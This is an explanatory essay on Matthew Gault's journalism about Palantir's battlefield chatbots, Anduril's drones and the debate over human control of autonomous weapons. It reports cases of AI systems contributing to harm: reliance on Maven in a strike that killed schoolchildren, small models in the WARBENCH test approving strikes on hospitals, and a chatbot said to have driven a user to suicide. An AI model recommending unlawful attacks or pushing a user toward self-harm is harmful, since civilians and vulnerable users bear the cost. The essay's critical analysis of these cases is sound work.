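# Matthew Gault's reporting on Palantir, Anduril and the military use of AI

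## Who Matthew Gault is and what these companies sell

Matthew Gault is an American journalist who writes about war, nuclear weapons and technology, including the companies that sell artificial intelligence for military use. Palantir makes software for handling data, and Anduril makes drones and other weapons. AI labs including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop the general-purpose models that the US defense department now also uses.

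The trade has grown quickly while Gault has covered it. In April 2023 he wrote a Vice article about a video in which Palantir demonstrated a battlefield chatbot, then still a novelty. By the end of August 2026 Pentagon staff could choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the department's own chatbot website, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Turse reported in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (2026).

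### Gault's career and his kind of journalism

Gault reported on defense before he reported on AI. He was a contributing editor at War Is Boring, which the journalist David Axe started as a webcomic in 2007. The site drew attention for its coverage of the defense industry, especially the F-35 fighter. In July 2015, War Is Boring and Reuters launched a podcast, War College, hosted by Gault and the Reuters editor Jason Fields. Its second episode, released on August 4 according to the hosts' episode list, was about how smart military drones would become. War College later became Angry Planet, according to Podsauce's *Learn about the most fascinating global news stories on ‘Angry Planet’*, and Gault still produces and co-hosts it.

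Talking Biz News, a site that tracks journalists' job changes, reported that he became a contributing editor at Vice in September 2015 and joined the staff of Motherboard, Vice's technology section, after more than five years of freelance and contributing work. That would put the staff appointment in late 2020 or later. At Motherboard he also hosted a podcast, CYBER. Fortune's *Vice Media, once valued at $5.7 billion, is shutting down Vice.com* (2024) reported that Vice decided in February 2024 to stop publishing on Vice.com and lay off several hundred people. The Fine Print's *A Master List of This Year’s Media Massacre Victims (Updated)* (2024) lists Gault among those laid off in that round.

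By March 2025 he was writing for Gizmodo, where his stories included one on the group chat in which Hegseth shared the timing of air strikes. By late April he was writing for 404 Media, a technology news site. Talking Biz News lists Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg among the site's four founders. Both had been senior editors at Motherboard while Gault worked there. The biography beside Gault's March 2026 podcast episode, *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, describes him as a freelancer who contributes regularly to 404 Media. He was also a 2025 fellow of Outrider, an organization that supports reporting on nuclear threats and climate change.

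404 Media's index of Matthew Gault's articles lists 211 posts. Most are short news stories about a single event, and his subjects include Texas data centers, video games and county meetings as well as the military. Many of the stories start from something a company or official has released. An earlier copy of the index, for example, includes stories from spring 2025 about a Telegram transparency report, an Army memo on equipment repair, and a US denial that the military had picked bombing targets from Twitter accounts.

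*The Man Who Wants AI to Help You 'Cheat on Everything'* (Gault, 2025), about the start-up Cluely, is a good example of the method. It discusses a commercial in which the company's founder bumbles through a date with the software's display in front of him. 404 Media then tried the product and wrote in the subheading that it "kinda sucks".

Gault is openly skeptical. In an episode note for *Angry Planet*, he and Fields contrast the government-run Manhattan Project with AI, which "is led by salesmen and corporations", and ask what could possibly go wrong. Vice's index of his work includes a January 2024 headline that begins "GOP Lawmakers Reveal They Don't Know How Launching Nukes Works".

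Reporters covering military AI often have little to work with beyond promotional videos and official statements. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that even basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how safe and effective they are, often stay hidden from Congress and the public. It added that because many of the systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check them. A company's video shows what the company thinks will appeal to a buyer, but it is much weaker evidence of how the product performs in the field, and any article that starts from one has the same limit.

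All of this is journalism, with no systematic theory of AI risk. Each of Gault's arguments is about a particular product or statement, so readers have to judge them one at a time.

### Language models and why they make things up

A large language model, such as GPT-4, Gemini or Claude, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers requests in ordinary language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. After each round, the developer's software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the actual text. Further training makes the model better at following instructions. When someone types a question, the model builds its answer one piece at a time, based on how likely each piece is to follow everything before it.

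A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, produced by the same process as a true one. Suppose an officer asks which enemy unit is holding a bridge. If the model has a current intelligence report to draw on, the most likely answer will usually be the right unit. Without one, it may still name a unit, because answers to such questions normally do, and the wrong name will read as smoothly as the right one. Developers reduce the problem by training models to admit uncertainty and by connecting them to searchable documents. Today's models make fewer such errors than those of 2023, but they still make some.

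Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Gizmodo that "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions." Her remarks, which appear in the AI Now Institute's *The destruction in Gaza is what the future of AI warfare looks like*, also include the broader claim that AI systems have high error rates in all tasks that require precision and safety. The first statement is true of AI in general, but it does not settle whether a given system is fit for use, since weather forecasts are predictions too and people sensibly rely on them. Judging a system's fitness requires knowing how often it is wrong at the task in question and whether anyone catches the mistakes. The Brennan Center found that this sort of information is not publicly available.

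Her point also applies to the software that recognizes vehicles in drone video. That software is usually trained on images and is a different kind of AI from the language models behind chatbots, but it too returns a best guess. Gault's reporting covers both kinds, which can fail in different ways. A language model may invent a report about a tank, while an image system may mistake a tractor for a tank.

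### Palantir

Palantir's main product is software that connects a customer's data. Large organizations keep their records in separate systems that do not work well together. An army keeps drone video, satellite pictures, intelligence reports and lists of its own units in different places. Palantir's software connects these sources so that a user can, for example, select a vehicle on a map and see the reports that mention it.

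In 2023 Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which runs other companies' language models on a customer's private network and data. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude mainly through Palantir, under a partnership that began in 2024, as Mathews reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (2026). "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told her, referring to the layers of software that make a system work. When an officer asks such a system a question, the model writes the answer, but Palantir's software controls which of the customer's files the model can reach and what happens to the answer, so a bad answer may come from either the model or the software.

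Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have AI pick out people and objects in drone video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract after some 4,000 employees signed a petition. In 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial images for the Pentagon, took over Maven. According to The Nation (2026), this allowed Palantir to build detailed maps into the software, which also went to Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East.

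Palantir reported nearly $2 billion in revenue from the US government in 2025, much of it from the defense department, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026). The total also includes civilian work, such as a platform for Immigration and Customs Enforcement's deportation efforts.

### Anduril

Unlike Palantir, which sells almost no hardware, Anduril sells a great deal of it. Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual reality headset and sold his company to Facebook, founded Anduril in 2017 with four others, three of whom had worked at Palantir. Rumage (2026) reports in *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* that the company has developed more than a dozen products. The first was Sentry, a surveillance tower that US Customs and Border Protection put on the Mexican border. Ghost is a quiet, helicopter-style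 reconnaissance drone. Roadrunner, a small jet that takes off and lands vertically, mainly destroys other drones. The company also makes Barracuda cruise missiles, a submarine, and Fury, an unmanned fighter that first flew in October 2025 and is meant to accompany piloted aircraft.

Anduril's software, Lattice, connects these machines. It combines readings from radar, cameras and other sensors, and directs drones and other machines in response. For instance, a tower might detect an approaching drone, and Lattice could pass the drone's position to a Roadrunner. The network also works in remote places with poor communications, which matters because a drone that loses contact with its operator must either continue on its own or abort its mission.

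Anduril also does business differently from older arms manufacturers. Usually the Pentagon asks for proposals and then pays the winning firm to develop a weapon. Anduril first spends its investors' money on development, then offers the government a finished product. This shifts much of the risk from the taxpayer to the investors and gives the company a strong reason to create demand for products it has already built, and Luckey has become a frequent public advocate for autonomous weapons.

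The US Army has merged 120 purchasing arrangements with Anduril into one ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. If the Army spent all of it, the average would be $2 billion a year, about what Palantir received from the whole US government in 2025. Rumage reports that Anduril expected revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026, roughly double the previous year's, and a loss of about $1 billion. That revenue forecast covers all of Anduril's customers, including allied governments, so it isn't directly comparable with Palantir's figure.

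### Who approves an attack

Much of the argument about these products concerns what a person must still do before a weapon fires. For example, an army might send out a drone to look for missile launchers. The drone's camera picks up a truck, and its onboard software classifies the truck as a launcher. The drone sends the picture to an operator and keeps circling, and it fires only if the operator approves the attack. Engineers and officials say such a system has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's action before the system carries it out.

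In a second case, the operator orders the drone before takeoff to destroy any launcher it finds inside a certain area. The drone finds the same truck, classifies it the same way and attacks. A person chose the area and the type of target, but nobody decided to hit this truck. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The advocacy group Public Citizen also calls such weapons "killer robots" in *A.I. Joe*. The two drones could be identical except for a software setting, so someone watching a promotional video of one in flight could not tell which kind it was.

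Many real systems fall in between. Lattice sometimes acts autonomously under human supervision, according to Rumage, and Luckey has said that Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. A kill switch lets an operator stop an attack, but if the attack goes ahead whenever the operator does nothing, the weapon is still autonomous in the sense above. In the industry, "autonomous" can also describe any machine that does part of its job unaided. A Sentry tower detects and tracks people autonomously, but it is a surveillance device and does not attack them.

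A human in the loop doesn't guarantee careful review either, because an operator with a long queue of targets and a few seconds for each may approve nearly everything the software proposes. In February 2026, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Yildirim cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that overreliance on Maven by members of Central Command was one of several failures that contributed to the strike.

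Companies often respond to such worries by pointing to guardrails, meaning limits on what a model may see and do, and records of its use. A guardrail might stop a model from opening files its user is not cleared to read, or let it draft an order but not send it. A log of each request would let investigators see later who asked for what. These measures do not make the model's answers more accurate, but they may limit the damage from a wrong answer and help people find out how it happened.

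## Palantir's battlefield chatbot and the claim that it is ethical

Palantir introduced AIP in a promotional video on April 25, 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. Gault wrote about it in Vice the next day, under a headline that sums up the company's assurance as "Totally Ethical Don't Worry About It". Half of the video shows a soldier using the software in a fictional confrontation, and the rest shows the settings that are supposed to control the models. Gault argues that the soldier has little real control and that the settings do nothing about the models' tendency to make things up.

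### The scenario and the settings

VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes a scenario in which a "military operator" monitors activity in eastern Europe. AIP alerts the operator that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks the chatbot for more details, then asks which enemy units are in the region, and it responds with a guess at the likely formation.

Next the operator asks for better pictures. AIP sends an MQ-9 Reaper drone to take them, and they show a T-80, a Soviet-era tank. The operator then has AIP generate three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment": an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or troops with Javelin anti-tank missiles. AIP passes the options up the chain of command. It also reports whether nearby troops have enough Javelins and helps organize the jamming of enemy communications.

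The half of the video that covers settings lists three open-source language models: Google's FLAN-T5 XL, Dolly-v2-12b from the software company Databricks, and a fine-tuned (further trained) copy of the start-up EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. All three were small enough for a customer to run on its own machines. Thompson (2026) writes in *Integrated AI*, a commentary on Palantir's software, that the company also connected AIP to larger commercial models such as GPT-4. Gault does not say which model wrote the answers in the scenario.

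Palantir says in the video that its controls rest on three pillars. Gault reports that the company claims AIP can run models on classified networks and on "devices on the tactical edge", meaning computers close to the fighting. Palantir also says that the customer decides what each model can see and do, and that AIP keeps a secure digital record as operators work. It calls these capabilities crucial for "mitigating" legal, regulatory and ethical risks. That is a more modest claim than Gault's headline suggests, since a company can reduce a risk without promising that the answers are right.

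### An operator who asks and approves

Gault accepts that the demo has a human in the loop, but he writes that the people in it appear to do "little more than ask the chatbot" for a plan and sign off on what it proposes. His argument is that if operators only ask and approve, and doing so takes little judgment, the human in the loop is little reassurance. He adds that drones had already made it easier to kill at a great distance, and that Palantir's software would automate more of the process.

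The premise about the operator's role is too strong, even for the scenario as Gault describes it. The operator sends a drone to check the first alert, and commanders choose among the options for attack. The request to the chatbot was for ways to target the equipment, so somebody had already decided to attack before the model proposed anything.

That last detail also supports Gault's argument, because all three options destroy the tank. None involves watching it or warning its crew off, and a commander who receives three ways to attack may not think to add a fourth option. Commanders review the options, but the operator's wording and the model's answer have already narrowed them.

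The drone pictures are a real check on the language model because it didn't generate them. A photograph can confirm that a tank is in the field, but it can't show by itself which unit the tank belongs to or what else that unit has nearby. Unless someone compares the model's estimate of the unit with other intelligence, that estimate goes up the chain of command unchecked, along with the picture.

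Whether approval amounts to control depends on how people treat advice, and experiments have produced very different figures. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with either an enemy or an ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

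The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In the second experiment, participants' first answers were right 65.0% of the time, but their final answers after the robot disagreed were right 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. Holbrook and colleagues did not model the task on real military procedure or recruit soldiers.

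In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

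In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough detail to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with advice, and the public in 9.0%. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better result, but the experiment can't prove it, and they surveyed the public three years before the cadets.

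Training can't fully explain the difference from Holbrook's figures, because Kahn's civilians also resisted bad advice much more often. The two experiments measure slightly different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that Kahn's participants could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's had to rely on a fading memory. If so, Palantir's operator has a good chance of catching a mistake about the tank but would struggle to catch one about the unit.

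People can also be wrong to reject a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew rejected this identification.

Gault also doesn't compare the chatbot with the way armies worked before. Commanders have long approved plans that staff officers wrote, and people defer to other people too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

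The software does reduce the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army corps that used Palantir's Maven with twenty people and roughly matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had needed more than two thousand. The army lost little if the missing people only moved data between systems, but if some of them questioned targets, it lost a check, and whoever gives final approval has to catch more of the bad targets. Overreliance on Maven reportedly contributed to the US strike on the Iranian school, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

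### Guardrails and wrong answers

Gault's other argument is about the models themselves. Palantir was putting existing models, which hallucinate, into a controlled environment rather than selling one built for military use. Its guardrails govern access, actions and records, but they don't make the models' answers true. Gault concludes that Palantir is offering "the illusion of safety and control".

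The premise that models give bad answers was plainly right about the small models of 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the military advice of more recent models in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each. Three military law experts wrote checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers.

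Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with recommendations that complied with the law of war in 92.0% of cases where a legal limit applied. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that ran on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and they often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects such places. When Li and colleagues compressed the models to save memory, the weakest of the three, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

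These results apply directly to the "tactical edge". Palantir presents the ability to run models near the fighting as part of its controlled system, but a portable device may only have room for a small model. The customer would then keep its data secure but get much worse advice.

The test has weaknesses. The three models that graded it also took it, which may have inflated their scores, and two of them ranked first and second. It evaluated models without any surrounding software or an officer reading the answers. It also measured whether advice was lawful, not whether the facts in it were right. Even so, the best model failed 8% of the time, which is too often for anyone to act on its advice without reviewing it.

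Gault's premise is that guardrails do not make answers true. They can't guarantee a correct answer, but permissions affect accuracy by determining what a model can see. If AIP takes the number of Javelins from a supply database, for example, the figure is as accurate as the database. Permissions can therefore improve an answer, or make it worse if they shut out a relevant file.

Even if the premise were always true, it would not justify the word "illusion." Suppose, using invented figures, that a model labels 1,000 vehicles in drone pictures and gets 50 wrong. If a reviewer checks every label and catches 80% of the errors, the number of wrong labels falls from 50 to 10.

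A rule about which files the model may open stops none of those ten, because the model was allowed to see the pictures. Requiring another person's approval before the model can send a target to a weapon adds a chance to catch them, though how good a chance depends on what that person looks at.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Wrong labels that pass |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer catches 80% of 50 errors | 10 |
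| The same reviewer, rushed, catches 40% | 30 |
| Another reviewer sees the same pictures and makes the same mistakes | 10 |
| Another reviewer gets fresh pictures and catches half of what is left | 5 |
| Engineers use the records to fix the model, which makes 30 errors in the next 1,000; one careful reviewer | 6 |

The digital record can't help with the first thousand vehicles, only with the next thousand, and only if someone discovers the mistakes and learns, for example, that most of the misidentified vehicles were tractors. In this example, haste does more harm than any of the controls does good, and none of the controls Gault describes sets a minimum review time.

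So permissions and records have some value, and Gault gives them too little credit. His stronger criticism is that the video offers no plan for dealing with the errors themselves. Palantir could have given an error rate for a stated task, or the share of errors that its customers' reviewers catch, but Gault's account of the video mentions neither.

Palantir gave a fuller account of its ethics when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked how it checks the human rights effects of such systems. In the answer, recorded in *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*, a spokesperson cited the company's published approach, under which AI is "a tool among other tools" to be judged in the full setting of its use. Palantir also holds that companies whose products help people use force "bear a responsibility to understand and confront" the ethical concerns. The focus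 on setting is a sensible answer to anyone who judges a model in isolation, since the people and procedures around it matter as much. But the response only states principles, so it leaves open how often the tool is wrong.

### What Gault's article rests on

Gault worked from the video, quoted no outside expert, and included no reply from Palantir to his criticisms. His quick news story still does a good job of pointing out what the advertisement leaves out. But it can't establish that Palantir had no answer, because a company may test for errors without mentioning it in a sales pitch.

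Other writers reached similar conclusions. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* described the system as an "ethical" and "legal" veneer, but it was reacting to the same video, so its agreement adds little evidence. Opinio Juris' *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025) argues more broadly that Palantir and Anduril both use the genre of "virtual military demonstrations" to claim authority over what future war will be like.

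The article's weakest evidence is a chatbot user's suicide. Gault notes that EleutherAI made GPT-NeoX-20B, one of the models in the video. He then writes that another EleutherAI model, which the start-up Chai had fine-tuned, "recently convinced" a Belgian man to kill himself after six weeks of conversation. The case is a reason to worry about companion chatbots and the people who confide in them, but it is very little evidence about whether a model can tell one tank unit from another. Chai had altered the model for a different product, and the harm came through a long personal exchange, whereas Palantir's operator asks a few factual questions. At most, the case shows that a fine-tuned open model can behave dangerously. Examples of models inventing military facts would have supported the argument better.

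### The demonstrations of 2026

In March 2026 Wired reported on later Palantir demonstrations and on Pentagon records. According to NDTV's account of the report, the demonstrations show chatbots helping analysts review intelligence and generate possible battle plans, with models such as Claude working through AIP. One demonstration opens much like the 2023 video. The system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images, and the analyst questions the chatbot.

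The models had changed far more than the script. Thompson describes a NATO event in November 2025 at which the menu in Palantir's software offered GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4. Hadean, a British company, connected a tool that used language models to write several courses of action, then simulated each one and compared the results. This partly answers Gault's complaint, because a simulation can expose a plan that won't work. But it can't correct the facts a plan starts from, so if the model has misjudged the enemy unit, the simulation tests the plan against the wrong enemy.

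By then the software was also in use in a war. The US military had Maven in every regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration by a Pentagon official that closely resembles Palantir's old scenario: Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, evaluates the available weapons and gives a commander options.

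The chatbot's part in this may be smaller than the demonstrations suggest. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets and served more as an interface that helped Maven's other parts work together. Much of Maven is older than any language model. An error could therefore start in the image recognition, the data or the chatbot's summary, and an operator who sees only the summary may not be able to tell which.

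The journalist Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and that Maven was in use with both image recognition and Claude. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a strike, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets long in advance. Manson also cautioned that AI may not be the reason for the speed.

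Once an operator approves a target, Palantir's software can now connect the sensor to the weapon, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with company representatives in May 2026. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A human is still in the loop, but how much control the soldier has depends on what the screen shows besides the software's conclusion and how long they have to look at it.

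## Anduril, Palmer Luckey and the case for autonomous weapons

Palantir's demonstrations show a soldier approving each attack. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argues that some weapons should be able to attack without that approval. He is also a showman, and articles about him often move from describing his personality to judging his products. A founder with terrible taste could still build a reliable drone. Even then, it might be wrong to let the drone choose its own targets.

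### The headset and the gear store

Only one article about Luckey is certainly Gault's, and the Gizmodo and 404 Media stories on Anduril may be by other writers. *Palmer Luckey Made a VR Headset That Kills the User* (Gault, 2022) describes a headset Luckey built in honor of the anime *Sword Art Online*, whose characters die in real life if they die in a game. Three explosive charges above the screen are aimed at the wearer's forebrain and go off when a light sensor detects a red screen flashing at a particular frequency.

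Gault worked from Luckey's blog post, which calls the headset "a piece of office art". Luckey wrote that he usually used such charges for a "different project", which he did not name. Gault then notes that Luckey's company was developing loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. The article does not establish that the charges came from Anduril, though a reader may infer it. The headset was a personal project, so it reveals little about how Anduril presents its weapons to the public.

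Luckey has never worn the headset because, he wrote, a "huge variety of failures" could kill the user at the wrong time. The headset detects a signal and kills without human approval, and its inventor doesn't trust it. Critics of autonomous weapons have much the same worry about drones. Luckey could fairly answer that the headset was untested office art and that an arms company tests its products, but the strength of that answer depends on Anduril's test record.

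In late November 2024, Anduril opened a store selling Hawaiian shirts printed with drones, with Luckey as the model. The store also sold "relics", pieces of aircraft that had crashed in tests, for $120. Gizmodo's *Palmer Luckey’s Defense Company Is Selling Loot Boxes of Drone Parts* describes their color-coded rarity labels, borrowed from video games, which rank an aluminum plate as common and a fuel cap as "legendary". Two listings were "mystery relics", with the part blurred out.

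The article concludes that Luckey wants to make the defense industry cool. It notes that Lockheed Martin also runs a store, but for a very different customer. The Spectator's *Is Anduril Industries building the future of warfare?* suggests that Luckey's image also appeals to venture capital investors, somewhat as the crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried's did. Luckey plays up this image in *Turning Soldiers into Superheroes*, a post about an Army headset, where he tells readers to take however crazy they imagine he is and "multiply it by ten".

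Luckey was blunter in a talk at Pepperdine University, covered in Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* (2024). He had studied journalism, and someone had recently asked him whether he still thought like a journalist. He recalled answering, "Absolutely not, I'm a propagandist," and added that he would "twist the truth" to make people believe what he needed them to. This is a good reason to check his factual claims against other sources, but it doesn't refute his arguments, which anyone can judge without trusting him.

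In the same talk he said that societies need a "warrior class" that is excited about violence "in pursuit of good aims". He said philosophers might reasonably call such people sick, and he counted himself among them. A country that wants to defend itself does need people to make its weapons, but that doesn't mean they should be excited about violence. An engineer who worries about a missile may be quicker to report that it doesn't work.

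Luckey has called Gizmodo "spiteful, unprofessional and dishonest", according to The Blaze's *Oculus creator fires back at 'politically obsessive journalists' as hit-piece culture dies*. He complains there about the site's old "Palmer Watch" feature and its attempts to photograph him, but doesn't dispute the Pepperdine quotations. Slashdot's *Anduril Founder Luckey* (2024) also includes the words about a warrior class and good aims.

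### Peace through strength

Luckey defends his trade mainly by arguing that weapons prevent wars. He told the Pepperdine audience that nations fight only when at least one of them misjudges who would win, because if both know, the weaker one gives in.

The political scientist James Fearon set out a more careful version of this argument in 1995. Suppose two countries are in dispute over territory worth 100, a war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and both believe that country A has a 70% chance of winning. War is then worth 60 to A (70 minus 10) and 20 to B (30 minus 10). Any deal that gives A between 60 and 80 is at least as good for both as fighting. But if each country believes it has the 70% chance, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much.

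Luckey is right that misjudgment can cause wars, but he goes too far in saying that only misjudgment does. Fearon showed that countries may also fight because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. If B sees A arming quickly and expects its own chance of winning to fall from 30% to 10%, it may attack now, even though both sides agree on today's odds. Any rapid military buildup carries this risk, including the one Luckey wants. In a May 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, he argued that America must rethink how it buys and manufactures weapons, and that it has become dangerously dependent on China.

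Luckey conceded at Pepperdine that the logic works poorly against jihadists. Gizmodo adds an objection from Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, who wrote in 2010 that faith in military power tempts governments to use it. His warning is about the stronger side, which Luckey treats as safe in his argument.

The argument also works for any country, so a Russian arms maker could make it too. In the example, A gets most of the territory because it is stronger, whether or not it has a right to it. Luckey therefore also has to assume that America and its friends will use their strength well. According to the Daily Dot, he has said that the United States should be "the world gun store" rather than the world police. By July 2024 Anduril said it was selling autonomous weapons to about ten countries, according to Michigan Public (2024), so he would have to assume this of all of them.

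This kind of deterrence also depends on both sides knowing how good the weapons are. If a drone performs worse than its owner thinks, the owner is overconfident, which is the mistake Luckey blames for wars.

### Tests and combat

The Altius, one of Anduril's best-known drones, shoots out of a tube, unfolds its wings and tail, and can carry a warhead of up to 30 pounds. The Pentagon bought some for itself and sent others to Ukraine. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using the Altius in 2024, after the drones crashed and missed their targets.

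The newspaper also reported several failures in the United States during 2025. In May more than a dozen drone boats failed in a Navy exercise off California that used Anduril's Lattice software, and sailors warned that the problems could cost lives. A mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, the unmanned fighter, during a ground test that summer. In August a test of Anvil, a drone that destroys other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. According to DroneXL's summary of a separate Reuters investigation, Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests, and Ghost reconnaissance drones failed against Russian jamming.

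Anduril replied that test failures are part of developing weapons. An article in Pirate Wires (2026), a friendly outlet, argued that America has always blown up hardware while developing good weapons. Well before the bad press, in Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024), Anduril vice president Diem Salmon said that simulation teaches "very little in the long run" and that live flights speed up the work. By then, Anduril had made more than 200 live flights in Hyperion, its program for autonomous aircraft.

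This is a good defense of crashes on a test range. A company that flies early and often will wreck more aircraft than one that waits. Anduril wasn't hiding the wreckage, since it was selling it for $120 apiece. The number of crashes means little without the number of flights. Two crashes in four flights would be a disaster, but two in 200 might be acceptable for a prototype.

Fury is the example that best fits the defense. According to Beyrer (2026), an editor at Anduril, it took off at the press of a button on October 31, 2025, after the engine trouble, and flew and landed under software control. The flight shows that the aircraft can fly itself, but it is much harder to show that it can fight beside a piloted jet.

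The defense doesn't fit Ukraine well, because soldiers there were using a finished product in combat and stopped using it. The Altius may have been no worse than its rivals, since Russian jamming has also defeated other Western weapons. But Luckey had presented Anduril as unusually well suited to this war. According to Slashdot, he said at Pepperdine that the company had supplied weapons two weeks into the invasion, and that getting involved earlier could have made "a really big difference". The Altius's reported performance makes that hard to believe, at least of that drone.

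Sales are weaker evidence that a weapon works than either side tends to assume. When Anduril unveiled its Roadrunner interceptor, Luckey said that an existing government customer had "operationally validated" it, but the company would not name the customer. 404 Media searched public records for about 25 seconds and found that the buyer was probably US Special Operations Command, which had paid more than $10 million. The search confirms that a customer existed, but it doesn't show how often the Roadrunner hits its target. The Army's ten-year contract with Anduril doesn't show how well the company's weapons perform either.

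### Letting a weapon choose

Luckey also bases his case for autonomy on jamming. An operator needs a radio link to steer a drone and see through its camera, and an enemy can drown out that link with noise. At Pepperdine, Luckey asked what moral victory there was if rules against systems that can get past jamming and "strike precisely" led to the use of larger bombs with more collateral damage. The reported trouble with Ghost suggests that he is right that jamming is a problem, and that Anduril had not solved it in that drone.

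However, jamming justifies less autonomy than Luckey wants. An operator can choose a particular truck while the link still works, then leave the software to follow it for the last mile. Letting the drone find and choose its own target is a much bigger step, and the need to survive jamming doesn't by itself show that the drone will choose well.

Luckey also compares autonomous weapons to landmines. He asked critics where the moral high ground is in a landmine that can't tell "a school bus full of kids" from a Russian tank. Armies already use weapons that kill without anyone deciding to at that moment, so a person who accepts mines can't consistently reject every autonomous weapon on principle. Most countries have joined a treaty against mines designed to kill people, but it doesn't ban mines designed for tanks, which could also destroy a bus. Critics who want to ban both kinds of mine can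 consistently oppose autonomous weapons too.

A mine is also a very low standard of comparison. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles cross an area, ten of them missile launchers, and that a drone's software recognizes nine of the ten but mistakes 2% of the other 990 vehicles for launchers. That software would be fairly accurate, and far more discriminating than a mine that explodes under whatever drives over it. Yet if drones attacked everything the software identified as a launcher, they would hit nine launchers and about 20 other vehicles.

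If an operator looked at each picture and rejected 80% of the mistakes, about four of those 20 vehicles would still be hit. It is therefore fairer to compare a drone that attacks alone with the same drone under an attentive operator, who will sometimes lose the link and have to call off the attack. Location also matters a great deal, because the software would have thousands of chances to make the mistake on a busy road but few in a stretch of desert where nearly every vehicle is a launcher.

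Luckey also said that America's adversaries were running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries out of using AI in weapons. The public record doesn't fit this claim well. In December 2023, the General Assembly passed a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it and China abstained, while the United States voted for it.

Unease about these weapons extends beyond Anduril's political opponents. The Federalist (2025), a conservative outlet that visited Anduril with Defense Secretary Hegseth, shared the company's alarm about China but still worried about the "fleeting role of human discernment" in war. According to Slashdot, one of Luckey's own co-founders has taken a position that contradicts his support for full autonomy.

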